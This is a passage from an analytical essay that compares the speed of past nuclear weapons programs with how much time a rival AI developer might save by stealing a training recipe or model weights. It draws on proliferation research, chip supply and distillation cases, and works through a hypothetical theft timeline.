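|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Bomb | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Bomb | 0 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 | Bomb | 0 |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Bomb | 0 |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Bomb | 6 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Bomb | 14 |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Bomb | 0 |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned | 6 |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned | 0 |
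| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb | 16 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb | 0 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned | 0 |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned | 11 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb | 12 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Unresolved | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned | 0 |

All seven programs that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones did, and they took about 17 years. Yet the later programs had far more published science to draw on, and nearly all the countries behind them had already run a research reactor for years. If a lack of information had been the main obstacle, the later programs should have been faster.

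The average of 17 years comes from three very different programs, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than five of the first seven countries, and Pakistan's 18 years include a period when it probably chose to stop just short of a bomb. Counting all the years of work, including work that never produced a bomb, makes better use of the data. The first seven programs all produced a bomb, in a combined 53 years of work, or one success every 7.6 years. Three of the later ten did, in a combined 159 years, or one every 53. By this measure the success rate fell by a factor of seven, and no single country accounts for the drop.

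Some of the fall has nothing to do with engineering. A war ended Iraq's program, Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the United States worked to stop South Korea from buying reprocessing technology. Hymans replies that inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. This is a good answer about inspections, but American pressure on allies began earlier.

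Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, does not think money explains the pattern either. He points out that the countries that succeeded were poorer per person when they started than the countries that failed.

### Hymans's explanation

Hymans blames political interference in scientific work. In his account, a bomb program runs well when its scientists and engineers control their own work, because they then make technical decisions on technical grounds and stay committed to the goal. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he argues that leaders are more likely to allow this in "legal-rational" states, where rules and habits discourage them from meddling in technical matters, than in "neopatrimonial" states, where a strongman can overrule anyone. Most early programs were in legal-rational states, and most later ones were in neopatrimonial states. He adds that a neopatrimonial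 leader who badly wants a bomb is likely to interfere more, which can slow the program.

India fits this well. It inherited a strong civil service from British rule, its scientists dominated the nuclear program, and it tested a device ten years after starting. China's program succeeded even though Mao did not respect experts. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who put professional skill ahead of political loyalty and shielded the scientists from Mao. China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target and two years before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many scientists to work on farms. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would not have finished before it began.

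If he is right about the window, Soviet help that brought China's bomb forward by only two or three years may have decided whether China had one before the late 1970s.

The Soviet Union is harder to explain. Hymans lists it among the programs whose scientists had professional autonomy, and they did have considerable freedom in their laboratories. But Beria threatened managers with prison, and political pressure led the project's leaders to copy the American bomb while their own scientists were developing a better one. The program still took only four years. Fear and interference evidently don't always slow a program down, at least when the government also supplies almost unlimited labour.

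It is also easy to mistake good results for good management. Nie's reputation as a brilliant manager rests partly on his program's success. In a stronger test, historians would rate each program's management from its early records, without considering how the program ended.

### Iraq

Iraq had money, foreign suppliers and a leader with unchecked power. It began its secret program after Israel bombed the unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Hymans believes the reactor had posed no real threat, and that the attack made Iraqi scientists eager to build the bomb that Saddam Hussein then ordered. Over the following years, their leaders' distrust and domineering wore down this commitment. The Diplomat (2012) quotes Hymans as saying that Iraqi scientists had no protection from Saddam's "moods and whims", whereas in China the Communist Party could sometimes restrain Mao.

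Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans reports that the program had also come to depend on foreign suppliers who were unreliable and exploited it.

Iraq did have a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had provided years before. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government ordered its scientists to turn the uranium into a single bomb within months, and they made almost no progress. Most programs have to wait years for fissile material, so this is a rare case of a weak program that already had some. It suggests that Iraq's difficulties went well beyond enrichment. But the scientists had only a few months before the war, too little time to tell whether they were stuck or had just begun.

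Experts disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb. The IAEA estimated the earliest date by which Iraq could have made one with its own uranium, and Hymans thinks even that estimate overrated the program. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, writes that Iraq was probably "only a few years away" from a rudimentary weapon. Iraq had enriched only tiny amounts of uranium, which supports Hymans's view. But neither Pakistan nor North Korea had a bomb nine years after starting, and both eventually built one. If a war had ended their programs at that point, Hymans's table would list them as failures too.

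Hymans objects to asking what would have happened if Iraq's nuclear program had continued. One would have to assume that Saddam never invaded Kuwait, although his personality and political needs drove the invasion, and that he still believed in the program. Hymans doubts that he did, because Saddam went to war without waiting for a bomb and then kept his nuclear workers inside their facilities as human shields. The warning is sensible, but it applies to every estimate of time saved.

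Iraq also shows that help can go to a step that doesn't determine how long a program takes. Kroenig counts Iraq as a recipient because Italy helped it with reprocessing, which is part of the plutonium route to a bomb. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, and the Italian help was of little use. Iraq's failure to build a bomb is therefore weak evidence about the effect of help with enrichment.

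### Whether help itself slows a program down

Hymans writes that well-managed programs can use foreign help to "supercharge their progress", while badly managed ones get much less from it and can even lose ground. This is close to the idea of absorptive capacity, but Hymans attributes the weakness to a country's government rather than to its engineers' skills, as others do.

He gives examples of help that backfired. Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, wanted a bomb, and from the early years of his program many young Yugoslav scientists trained in Western laboratories. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers later moved to the West permanently, including several of Tito's leading nuclear advisers. Some who stayed opposed the bomb, among them the physicist Ivan Supek, who became a prominent antinuclear activist. Carrigan found that nearly all successful programs had sent people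 abroad to train, but a program benefits only if those people return and want to do the work.

In Argentina, President Juan Perón hired Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, to work on controlled fusion. Perón announced a breakthrough that turned out to be a misreading of the experiment, and he lost the support of Argentina's own physicists by backing Richter. This was not a bomb program, and Hymans leaves Argentina off his list because he found that it never had one. But it illustrates how a government that imports experts may not be able to tell a good one from a fraud if it has none of its own.

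Montgomery goes further than Hymans, arguing in his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me" that nuclear assistance sometimes impedes nuclear programs. According to a Wilson Center profile of his research, this is because nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to move from one setting to another. The profile cites the fact that every other country has taken longer than the Manhattan Project, but that proves little about help, because countries that had none also took longer. Montgomery's stronger evidence comes from Pakistan and Iran, where Khan's designs led engineers into harder work than they might otherwise have chosen.

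Hymans's durations and Kroenig's list of recipients allow a rough comparison that neither of them makes. Among the programs that succeeded, the four with official help took almost 18 years on average, while the six without it took less than six years.

However, the 18 years include time before the help arrived. North Korea had been working for 17 years before it first received official help. That help concerned enrichment, but the country's first bomb used plutonium. Counting years with help separately from years without it is fairer, and leaves only a small difference. The 100 years of work with help produced four bombs, or one every 25 years, while the 112 years without help produced six, or one every 19.

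The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished before any country on Kroenig's list received help. Without them, the programs that had no help produced three bombs in a combined 99 years, or one every 33, and help appears useful. Help can thus look harmful, nearly irrelevant or mildly beneficial depending on how the same 17 programs are counted. Excluding those three is the best of these choices because they had no chance of getting help. The resulting advantage, about 1.3 to 1, is much smaller than Kroenig's hazard ratio of 4.4 for states with programs, but it lies within his margin of error. It also does not adjust for the differences between countries that his model tries to control for.

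### Civilian help and the decision to start

Most nuclear help is civilian, but some researchers believe it spreads weapons anyway. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analyzed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller's summary of this literature, countries that received IAEA aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

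Miller studied power reactors and found no clear effect. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, and counted a country as having an energy program if it was operating or building a power reactor.

| Country-years | Number | Chance of starting a weapons program that year |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
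| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% |

Countries with an energy program were more than twice as likely to start a weapons program, but if only finished reactors count, countries with one were less likely to start than countries without. Both comparisons use only 15 starts. Countries with an energy program account for 4 of them, or 1 if the reactor has to be running. After Miller controlled for wealth and industry, the odds of starting were 1.4 times as high with an energy program, which was not statistically significant. Having an industrial economy multiplied the odds by about seven.

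He then looked at 17 weapons programs active after 1954, a slightly different list from Hymans's. Four of the nine countries with an energy program got a bomb, compared with three of the eight without one.

Miller accepts that an energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles that offset this. Reactors and foreign contracts give intelligence agencies more to watch, so other governments are more likely to detect a parallel weapons program. Countries with reactors also have more to lose from sanctions, because only 12 countries make fuel for the most common type of reactor. Iraq and North Korea both avoided some scrutiny by working without a civilian energy program. In 1983, when Iraq was already working on enrichment, the CIA found no identifiable weapons program there and thought that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically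 on a foreign reactor.

Even if Miller is right that civilian help leaves countries no more likely to end up with a bomb, it could still save a program a great deal of time. How often countries start programs is an even worse guide to speed. Suppose five capable countries would each build a bomb in six years without help. Help cuts this to five years, but also leads five weaker countries to start programs that take 15 years. The average rises from six years to ten, although help slowed no program down. So if Fuhrmann is right that cooperation encourages countries to start programs, it may have drawn in less capable countries and contributed to the slowdown that Hymans found.

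Suppliers may also use help to prevent proliferation. *Supply to Deny*, an article in the Journal of Global Security Studies, argues that studies linking assistance to weapons programs have drawn attention away from how assistance can limit them. A theoretical paper, *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, suggests one way this could happen. A supplier that gives technical help learns how competent the recipient is, and can then judge what other concessions to offer it. If suppliers buy off the most capable recipients, those countries will never build a bomb, and statistics will understate how much the help had advanced them. The paper assumes that assistance brings a bomb closer, so it provides no evidence on how much time help saves.

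### How far the data can be trusted

Hymans calls all lists of past weapons programs "quite unreliable", including his own. He cites a 2009 article by Montgomery and Scott Sagan, "The Perils of Predicting Proliferation", on how the lists differ and what problems they share. He changed Singh and Way's list by removing Argentina, adding Syria and reclassifying Yugoslavia from having considered a bomb to having pursued one. He also dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its 2006 test a failure. Other researchers use 2006, which would shorten North Korea's program from 29 years to 26 and the average for later successes from about 17 years to 16.

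The date of Israel's first weapon matters more for the earlier group. Hymans gives the program 15 years, but dating the weapon to 1967, as Kroenig does, would cut that to nine and lower the average for the first seven programs from 7.6 years to 6.7. Neither change removes the slowdown, and Hymans says other researchers' lists show the same trend.

Miller's results are more sensitive to how individual cases are treated. In his simplest statistical model, energy programs had a nearly significant effect on the decision to start a weapons program (*p* = 0.09). When he dropped Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began, the *p*-value rose to 0.26. Miller codes North Korea as having no energy program, because an international consortium began building power reactors there in 2002 but stopped the next year. If North Korea is counted as having one, the success rate is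 5 in 10 with an energy program and 2 in 7 without, which would seem to support the opposite conclusion. Under two alternative lists of weapons programs, there is little sign of an advantage either way.

He acknowledges that rare events make it hard to detect a real effect, but points out that most of his estimates are small and negative. His results are good evidence against a very large effect, but with so few cases they are poor evidence that the effect is zero.

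So few countries have built bombs that researchers can also easily find patterns that mean nothing. Miller, citing a study by Mark Bell, notes that researchers have identified more than thirty apparently significant predictors of proliferation. Hymans's list contains only ten successes, so there are more than three predictors for every success. Some of the predictors are surely real, but others may fit the past by chance and would do badly at predicting which country will build a bomb next.

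Expert forecasts have also been inaccurate. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked in the American nuclear weapons establishment, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized country with enough talent, money and determination could build a bomb less than three years after deciding to. No program in Hymans's table took less than three years.

### Which findings conflict

| Study | Kind of help or other cause | Outcome | Result |
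|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Official help with weapon design, fissile material, enrichment or reprocessing | Getting a bomb | More likely |
| Montgomery | Nuclear designs, equipment and other assistance | Speed of development | Little gain, sometimes a loss |
| Hymans | Political interference in scientific work | Years taken, and failure | Later programs slower and less successful |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Starting a program, getting a bomb | Both more likely |
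| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle | Pursuing or getting a bomb | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors, running or under construction | Starting a program, getting a bomb | No clear effect |

Kroenig's and Hymans's findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Kroenig compares countries in the same year, while Hymans compares early programs with late ones. Countries that received help could have done better than others at every date while programs everywhere were becoming slower.

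Fuhrmann and Miller overlap more. Miller attributes their different results to more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Both could therefore be right, but the explanation also raises a doubt about Fuhrmann's finding. A government that already wants a bomb may sign agreements to get training and technology, and the agreements would then be a result of its ambition rather than the cause.

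The clearest contradiction is between Fuhrmann and Kroenig. Fuhrmann finds that civilian cooperation makes a country more likely to get a bomb, whereas Kroenig finds that countries with help on research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to get one. Some of the difference may be because the agreements Fuhrmann studied cover more than reactors, but the two studies can't both be right about civilian help in general.

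Kroenig and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their evidence comes mostly from different countries. Kroenig's result depends on China, Israel and Pakistan. Montgomery used Iran, Libya and North Korea to argue that transfers achieve little, and all three appear in Kroenig's data as recipients without a bomb. The two accounts disagree directly only about Pakistan. Even there both could be right, since Khan's stolen drawings may have delayed the program by years, while the bomb design and enriched uranium from China saved some time.

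## What this suggests about the delay after an AI recipe is stolen

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history for years, usually to answer other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Most deal with arms races, treaties, inspections or safety rules. The review mentions only a few that discuss secrecy or spying, and none that estimates how long a thief would need to use a stolen method.

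Delays in nuclear programs can be used to estimate delays in AI only if the same kinds of work take up the time in both. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different to compare. Hatz replies that most writers who compare them don't need them to be closely alike, because they use nuclear history as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals. That is a good defence of a treaty proposal, but it doesn't extend to an estimate of delay, which does depend on a close likeness.

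The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that a roundtable of more than 60 specialists found the nuclear comparison "informative and incomplete". They pointed out that governments developed and controlled the bomb, while private companies lead AI research. Whoever steals an AI recipe may therefore be a company that already has a working laboratory, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build its weapons laboratory after it received the detailed plan of the plutonium bomb.

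### What AI writers took from the history of spying

The 2021 essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concluded that theft could matter a great deal if AI progress depends on a few abstract insights, because spies can pass these on easily. Theft would matter less if the scaling hypothesis is right, meaning that existing methods will produce transformative AI once developers make the networks large enough. In that case, no algorithm would be as valuable to steal as the plutonium bomb design was, though stolen ideas about data or about assembling enough computing power could still help.

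The essay also argues that spies can't easily steal research "taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on. But a thief who only wants to reproduce an existing model needs less taste than a laboratory that wants to lead, because the model's developer has already chosen what to try.

Ord used the same history to argue that AI developers can't postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. Even with security as good as Los Alamos had, he expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, leaving rivals "only just behind". The Soviet case supports his estimate of how fast ideas leak better than his conclusion that rivals would be close behind. Beria had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb about three months after the Americans tested it, but the Soviets took another 46 months to test their own. An AI rival might reproduce a stolen method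 much faster, but the history of the bomb gives no reason to expect it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he wrote that the American laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 times larger, or possibly 100 times larger. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs.

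Aschenbrenner also thinks the German nuclear program stayed on the wrong path because the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. But the Germans seem to have overlooked the correct result that Soviet physicists published that year, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too, although his name would have made it more noticeable.

### How much time a better recipe is worth

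Aschenbrenner's estimate is in computing power, but it can be converted into time. He assumes that better algorithms alone make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about two years of algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold advantage equals about four.

Those figures are too high for a rival that is also buying chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. "Effective compute", the combined effect of more chips and better methods, therefore grows by a factor of about 3 × 5 = 15 each year. A rival improving that fast would gain a factor of ten in about 10 months and a factor of 100 in about 20, so stealing the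 advantage would save it about 10 to 20 months even if Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage's size. The theft would save less time on later models, because the rival would eventually have found some of the methods itself.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give reason to doubt that secret methods are worth so much at the frontier. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each model's performance came from the computing power used in training, methods shared across the field, and advantages specific to one developer. Computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic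 progress was worth a factor of 7.5.

Methods mattered much more for models below the frontier. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and proprietary methods contributed about as much to such gains as shared ones. A stolen recipe would therefore do more to help a rival with few chips match an older model than to help it take the lead.

These results are a limited guide to theft. They rest mainly on one test, and the data end in March 2025. The statistical model gives each developer a fixed advantage for the whole period, so a secret that a company discovered halfway through would mostly count as unexplained variation, which was large. A developer's advantage also includes its engineers' skill, which a thief can't copy from a file.

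Mertens and colleagues also found that one company could train two models that differed more than 40-fold in efficiency. The models' different purposes may explain part of this gap, but the finding suggests that a thief who took the recipe for the wrong model might gain little.

How much a stolen recipe helps also depends on the recipient's computing power. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research showing that many algorithmic improvements give larger gains in larger training runs. A rival with a small cluster would gain less from a recipe with such improvements than the recipe's owner does.

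### How the stages compare

| Bomb program | AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Computing power | Developers can buy, rent and reuse chips |
| Bomb designs and plant data | Recipe | A better recipe also reduces the computing power needed |
| Operating a plant | Running a large training job | Engineers can try methods on a small scale first |
| Finished bomb | Model weights | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

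Computing power resembles fissile material in that it is expensive and one country has most of it. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited in the law and policy journal Just Security, found that the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. But chips, unlike the plutonium in a bomb, can be reused to train one model after another. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists smuggling, domestic production and remote access to foreign hardware as ways for China to close the gap, and the last of these has no equivalent in a bomb program.

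The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. But analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. A thief with the V3 recipe could have skipped some of the earlier research but would still have needed access to suitable machines.

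An AI recipe contains both the design of the product and the data on how to produce it, which a bomb program gets from two kinds of document. It differs from these documents because a better recipe can shorten the wait for chips. Khariton's copy of the American bomb did not get the Soviet Union plutonium any sooner, but an AI recipe that is twice as efficient halves the computing power a rival needs.

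The nearest nuclear parallel is the plutonium route. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen information about this route helped the Soviet Union make do with poor uranium ore. Theft of an efficient AI recipe could weaken export controls on chips in the same way. The paper concludes that controls on information and materials can support each other.

Tacit knowledge probably matters most during a large training run. Many chips have to work together for weeks, and the staff must notice when something goes wrong and decide whether to stop. Soviet engineers with stolen plant data still struggled to keep their enrichment machines running. Even the writer Gwern Branwen, who supports the scaling hypothesis, warned people copying such work to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

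### Why stolen weights are different

Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished product and can run or modify it at once. Aschenbrenner compares this to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. China's gift of enriched uranium to Pakistan is a real case that comes closer, because it let Pakistan skip a stage of production without learning how to do it. But the uranium was enough for only two bombs, while a thief can copy weights indefinitely. Hatz reports that researchers who study controls on computing power see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights.

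*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing power to run the model. If each answer takes a lot of computation and the thief uses the model on a large scale, running it could cost far more than training it did.

A stolen recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although, unlike stolen weights, it doesn't give them a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that had stolen the method before it was published could have applied it to each new model. Stolen weights can also help with later models, because they reveal some of the methods behind them.

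A rival that has neither the weights nor the recipe can still use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train its K3 model.

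Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, has no close nuclear equivalent, because nobody could learn to make a bomb by querying an existing one. Its success would be weak evidence of how long a rival needs to follow a stolen recipe.

### What the known thefts reveal

US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to start his own company in China. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, the engineer pasted material from Google's source files into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions this case along with Yahoo's lawsuit against one of its engineers.

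These cases make theft by insiders look easy, but they provide almost no evidence about residual delay. Estimating it requires knowing when a recipient got the recipe and when it trained a comparable model. Historians know the equivalent dates for the Soviet bomb. For the AI cases, we know at most the date of the theft, and a company that had succeeded with a stolen recipe would have good reason to hide it.

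Specialists are more confident that theft can happen than they are about its effects. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, warned that hackers and insiders could give Chinese companies algorithmic secrets, training data and access to models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless employees or recruit informants. Their report did not estimate the damage from any particular theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes protecting algorithmic secrets as more neglected than protecting weights, and recommends studying how the Manhattan Project kept its information secure.

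The secrets also vary widely in size. Some of the RAND experts said an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system can contain tens of thousands of lines of code.

A secret that can be explained in a phone call takes little tacit knowledge to understand, at least for a recipient who already builds similar systems. But understanding an idea can account for a small part of the delay that remains after a theft. This was the case for the first Soviet reactor, which started nearly four years after the spies' tip about natural uranium.

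### A hypothetical theft

In a hypothetical case, a rival already has all the chips it needs. The rival would take nine months to find a recipe as good as the leader's, then three months to adapt it to its own systems and train a model. Without theft, it finishes in 9 + 3 = 12 months. If it steals the recipe and spends one month checking it, it finishes in 1 + 3 = 4 months. The theft saves eight months and leaves a residual delay of four.

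Now suppose the chips take eight months to obtain, and the rival orders them at the start but can't adapt the recipe until they arrive. With the stolen recipe, it finishes in 8 + 3 = 11 months. Without the theft, it would still finish in 12, because the chips would arrive a month before its own recipe was ready. The theft now saves one month instead of eight, because the rival has the recipe early but must still wait for the chips.

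The table adds two more cases, with all times in months.

| Case | Recipe ready | Chips ready | Adapting and training | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, chips in hand | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 | none |
| Theft, chips in hand | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| No theft, chips take 8 months | 9 | 8 | 3 | 12 | none |
| Theft, chips take 8 months | 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Theft, recipe halves the chips needed | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
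| Theft, recipe written for other hardware | 1 | 8 | 6 | 14 | −2 |

In the fifth case, the stolen recipe is so efficient that the rival needs only half as many chips, which arrive in half the time. The theft saves five months, even though the chip supply still delays the rival. An estimate that treats the recipe and the chips as separate problems would leave out this saving.

In the last case, the leader wrote the recipe for different hardware, and adapting it takes six months instead of three. The rival finishes two months later than it would have with its own recipe. A well-run company would probably notice and go back to its own work. Pakistan's engineers may have made a similar mistake when they gave up a simple centrifuge for the one in Khan's drawings.

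### Whether the Soviet estimates carry over

The estimates for the Soviet bomb imply that spying saved about 27 to 43 percent of the time the program would otherwise have taken from August 1945. Saving the same share of the 12 months in the example would cut roughly three to five months, leaving seven to nine.

We have no good reason to trust this calculation. In the hypothetical case, the theft could shorten the schedule by as much as 67 percent or even lengthen it, depending on the chips and the hardware. The Soviet percentages reflect how long that program had to wait for uranium and plutonium, so they would be a reasonable guide only for an AI rival whose chips and recipe took up similar shares of its schedule.

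The number of years saved carries over to AI even less well. Historians usually credit Soviet spying with saving two or three years. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. A rival that would otherwise match a new model seven months after its release could save at most seven months by stealing the recipe on release day, even if it could reproduce the model overnight.

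Lags varied widely even among nuclear technologies. By Ord's dates, China was 19 years behind the United States in testing an atomic bomb, 15 years behind with the hydrogen bomb and 12 with the intercontinental missile. If the lag for one weapon was a poor guide to the lag for the next in the same country, nuclear lags probably don't predict the lag for language models well.

The seven-month figure is an average over models that developers produced in many different ways, so it does not estimate the delay that remains after theft either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways laboratories with less computing power can keep up: improving their own algorithms and data faster, reproducing the leaders' innovations, or using the leaders' models, for example by training on their answers. All three shorten the measured lag. A skilled laboratory that stole nothing and a weaker one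 that stole a great deal could both be seven months behind.

The seven-month lag also doesn't show how far behind Chinese companies would be without any of this help. If distillation or undiscovered thefts have already shortened the lag, it would otherwise be longer than seven months, and the help could have saved them more time than the remaining gap. But Chinese developers may also be more skilled than the lag suggests, because they are short of chips. Just Security attributes part of the gap to the American advantage in computing power, so Chinese developers with as many chips might be less than seven months behind.

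The measurements can understate a company's lead. A company that delays releasing a finished model appears less far ahead than it is, and test scores can make a follower look closer than it is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports an argument that distillation may let Chinese laboratories match benchmark results without the underlying ability to achieve them alone.

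### What would shorten the delay

An AI developer can test many stolen methods by training small models before it risks a large run. Soviet designers lacked the plutonium for a bomb until 1949, so they couldn't test a complete one before then. Gordin argues that checking stolen information can take as long as discovering it. His argument is weaker for AI because small models allow quick trials, though these help less with methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

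Developers in different countries also build on many of the same published methods and public programming tools, so a rival will recognise much of a stolen recipe and already have the software to run parts of it. A leading AI company in China is far better able to use technology acquired from others than Libya was when it bought centrifuges it couldn't use. A country with no experienced AI laboratory might do as badly as Libya, though it could sell the recipe to someone better placed to use it.

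Some stolen methods also need few extra chips. Developers apply post-training methods after a model's main training, and these usually cost much less than the main training did. A rival that already has a good model could use a stolen post-training method without waiting for a new cluster.

People who change jobs can bring skills that documents leave out. Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on a Google paper to recruit them. The story is second-hand, but the method is plausible and usually legal. Recruiting also avoids a problem the Soviet Union had with spies who moved there. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how they were less useful because Soviet officials did not fully trust them.

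AI coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, could do much of the work of adapting a recipe to other systems. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time they would save a thief. They would also help a rival developing its own recipe. If agents halved every stage in the first version of the example, the residual delay after a theft would fall from four months to two, and development without theft would fall from twelve months to six. The theft would then save four months instead of eight. Anything that speeds up AI research in general can therefore shorten the delay after a theft while reducing the benefit of stealing the recipe.

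### What would lengthen it

A copy of the 1945 American bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but AI recipes become outdated much faster. If effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, the leader's will be about 2.5 times as large after four months and 12 times as large after eleven. In the example, by the time the rival that has to wait for chips matched the leader's old model, the leader would have long since surpassed it. Whether this counts as a long delay depends on the rival's aim. If it wants a particular capability, such as a certain level of hacking skill, what matters is when it reproduces the old model. If it wants to catch up, it has to keep stealing or learn to improve the recipe on its own.

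Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long an insight stays valuable. Some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers them or something better replaces them, while other insights may last for years. A thief who needs four months to use a recipe gains little from an idea with a shelf life of three months.

Chip shortages could delay a rival more than trouble understanding the recipe. Governments can worsen these shortages with export controls, though Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that such controls may only delay the spread of AI, not contain it permanently. The longer a rival waits for chips, the less time a stolen recipe saves, unless the recipe also reduces the number of chips the rival needs.

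Export controls may also push a rival towards hardware that the recipe was not written for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that some innovations work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software, and so may never spread to other developers. Settings that work well on one kind of chip may make training slow or unstable on another, and the recipe may not explain why the original engineers chose them. Engineers who had worked on the original system could probably fix many of these problems. A rival with only the documents would have to find the causes by experiment, using the scarce chips it needs for training.
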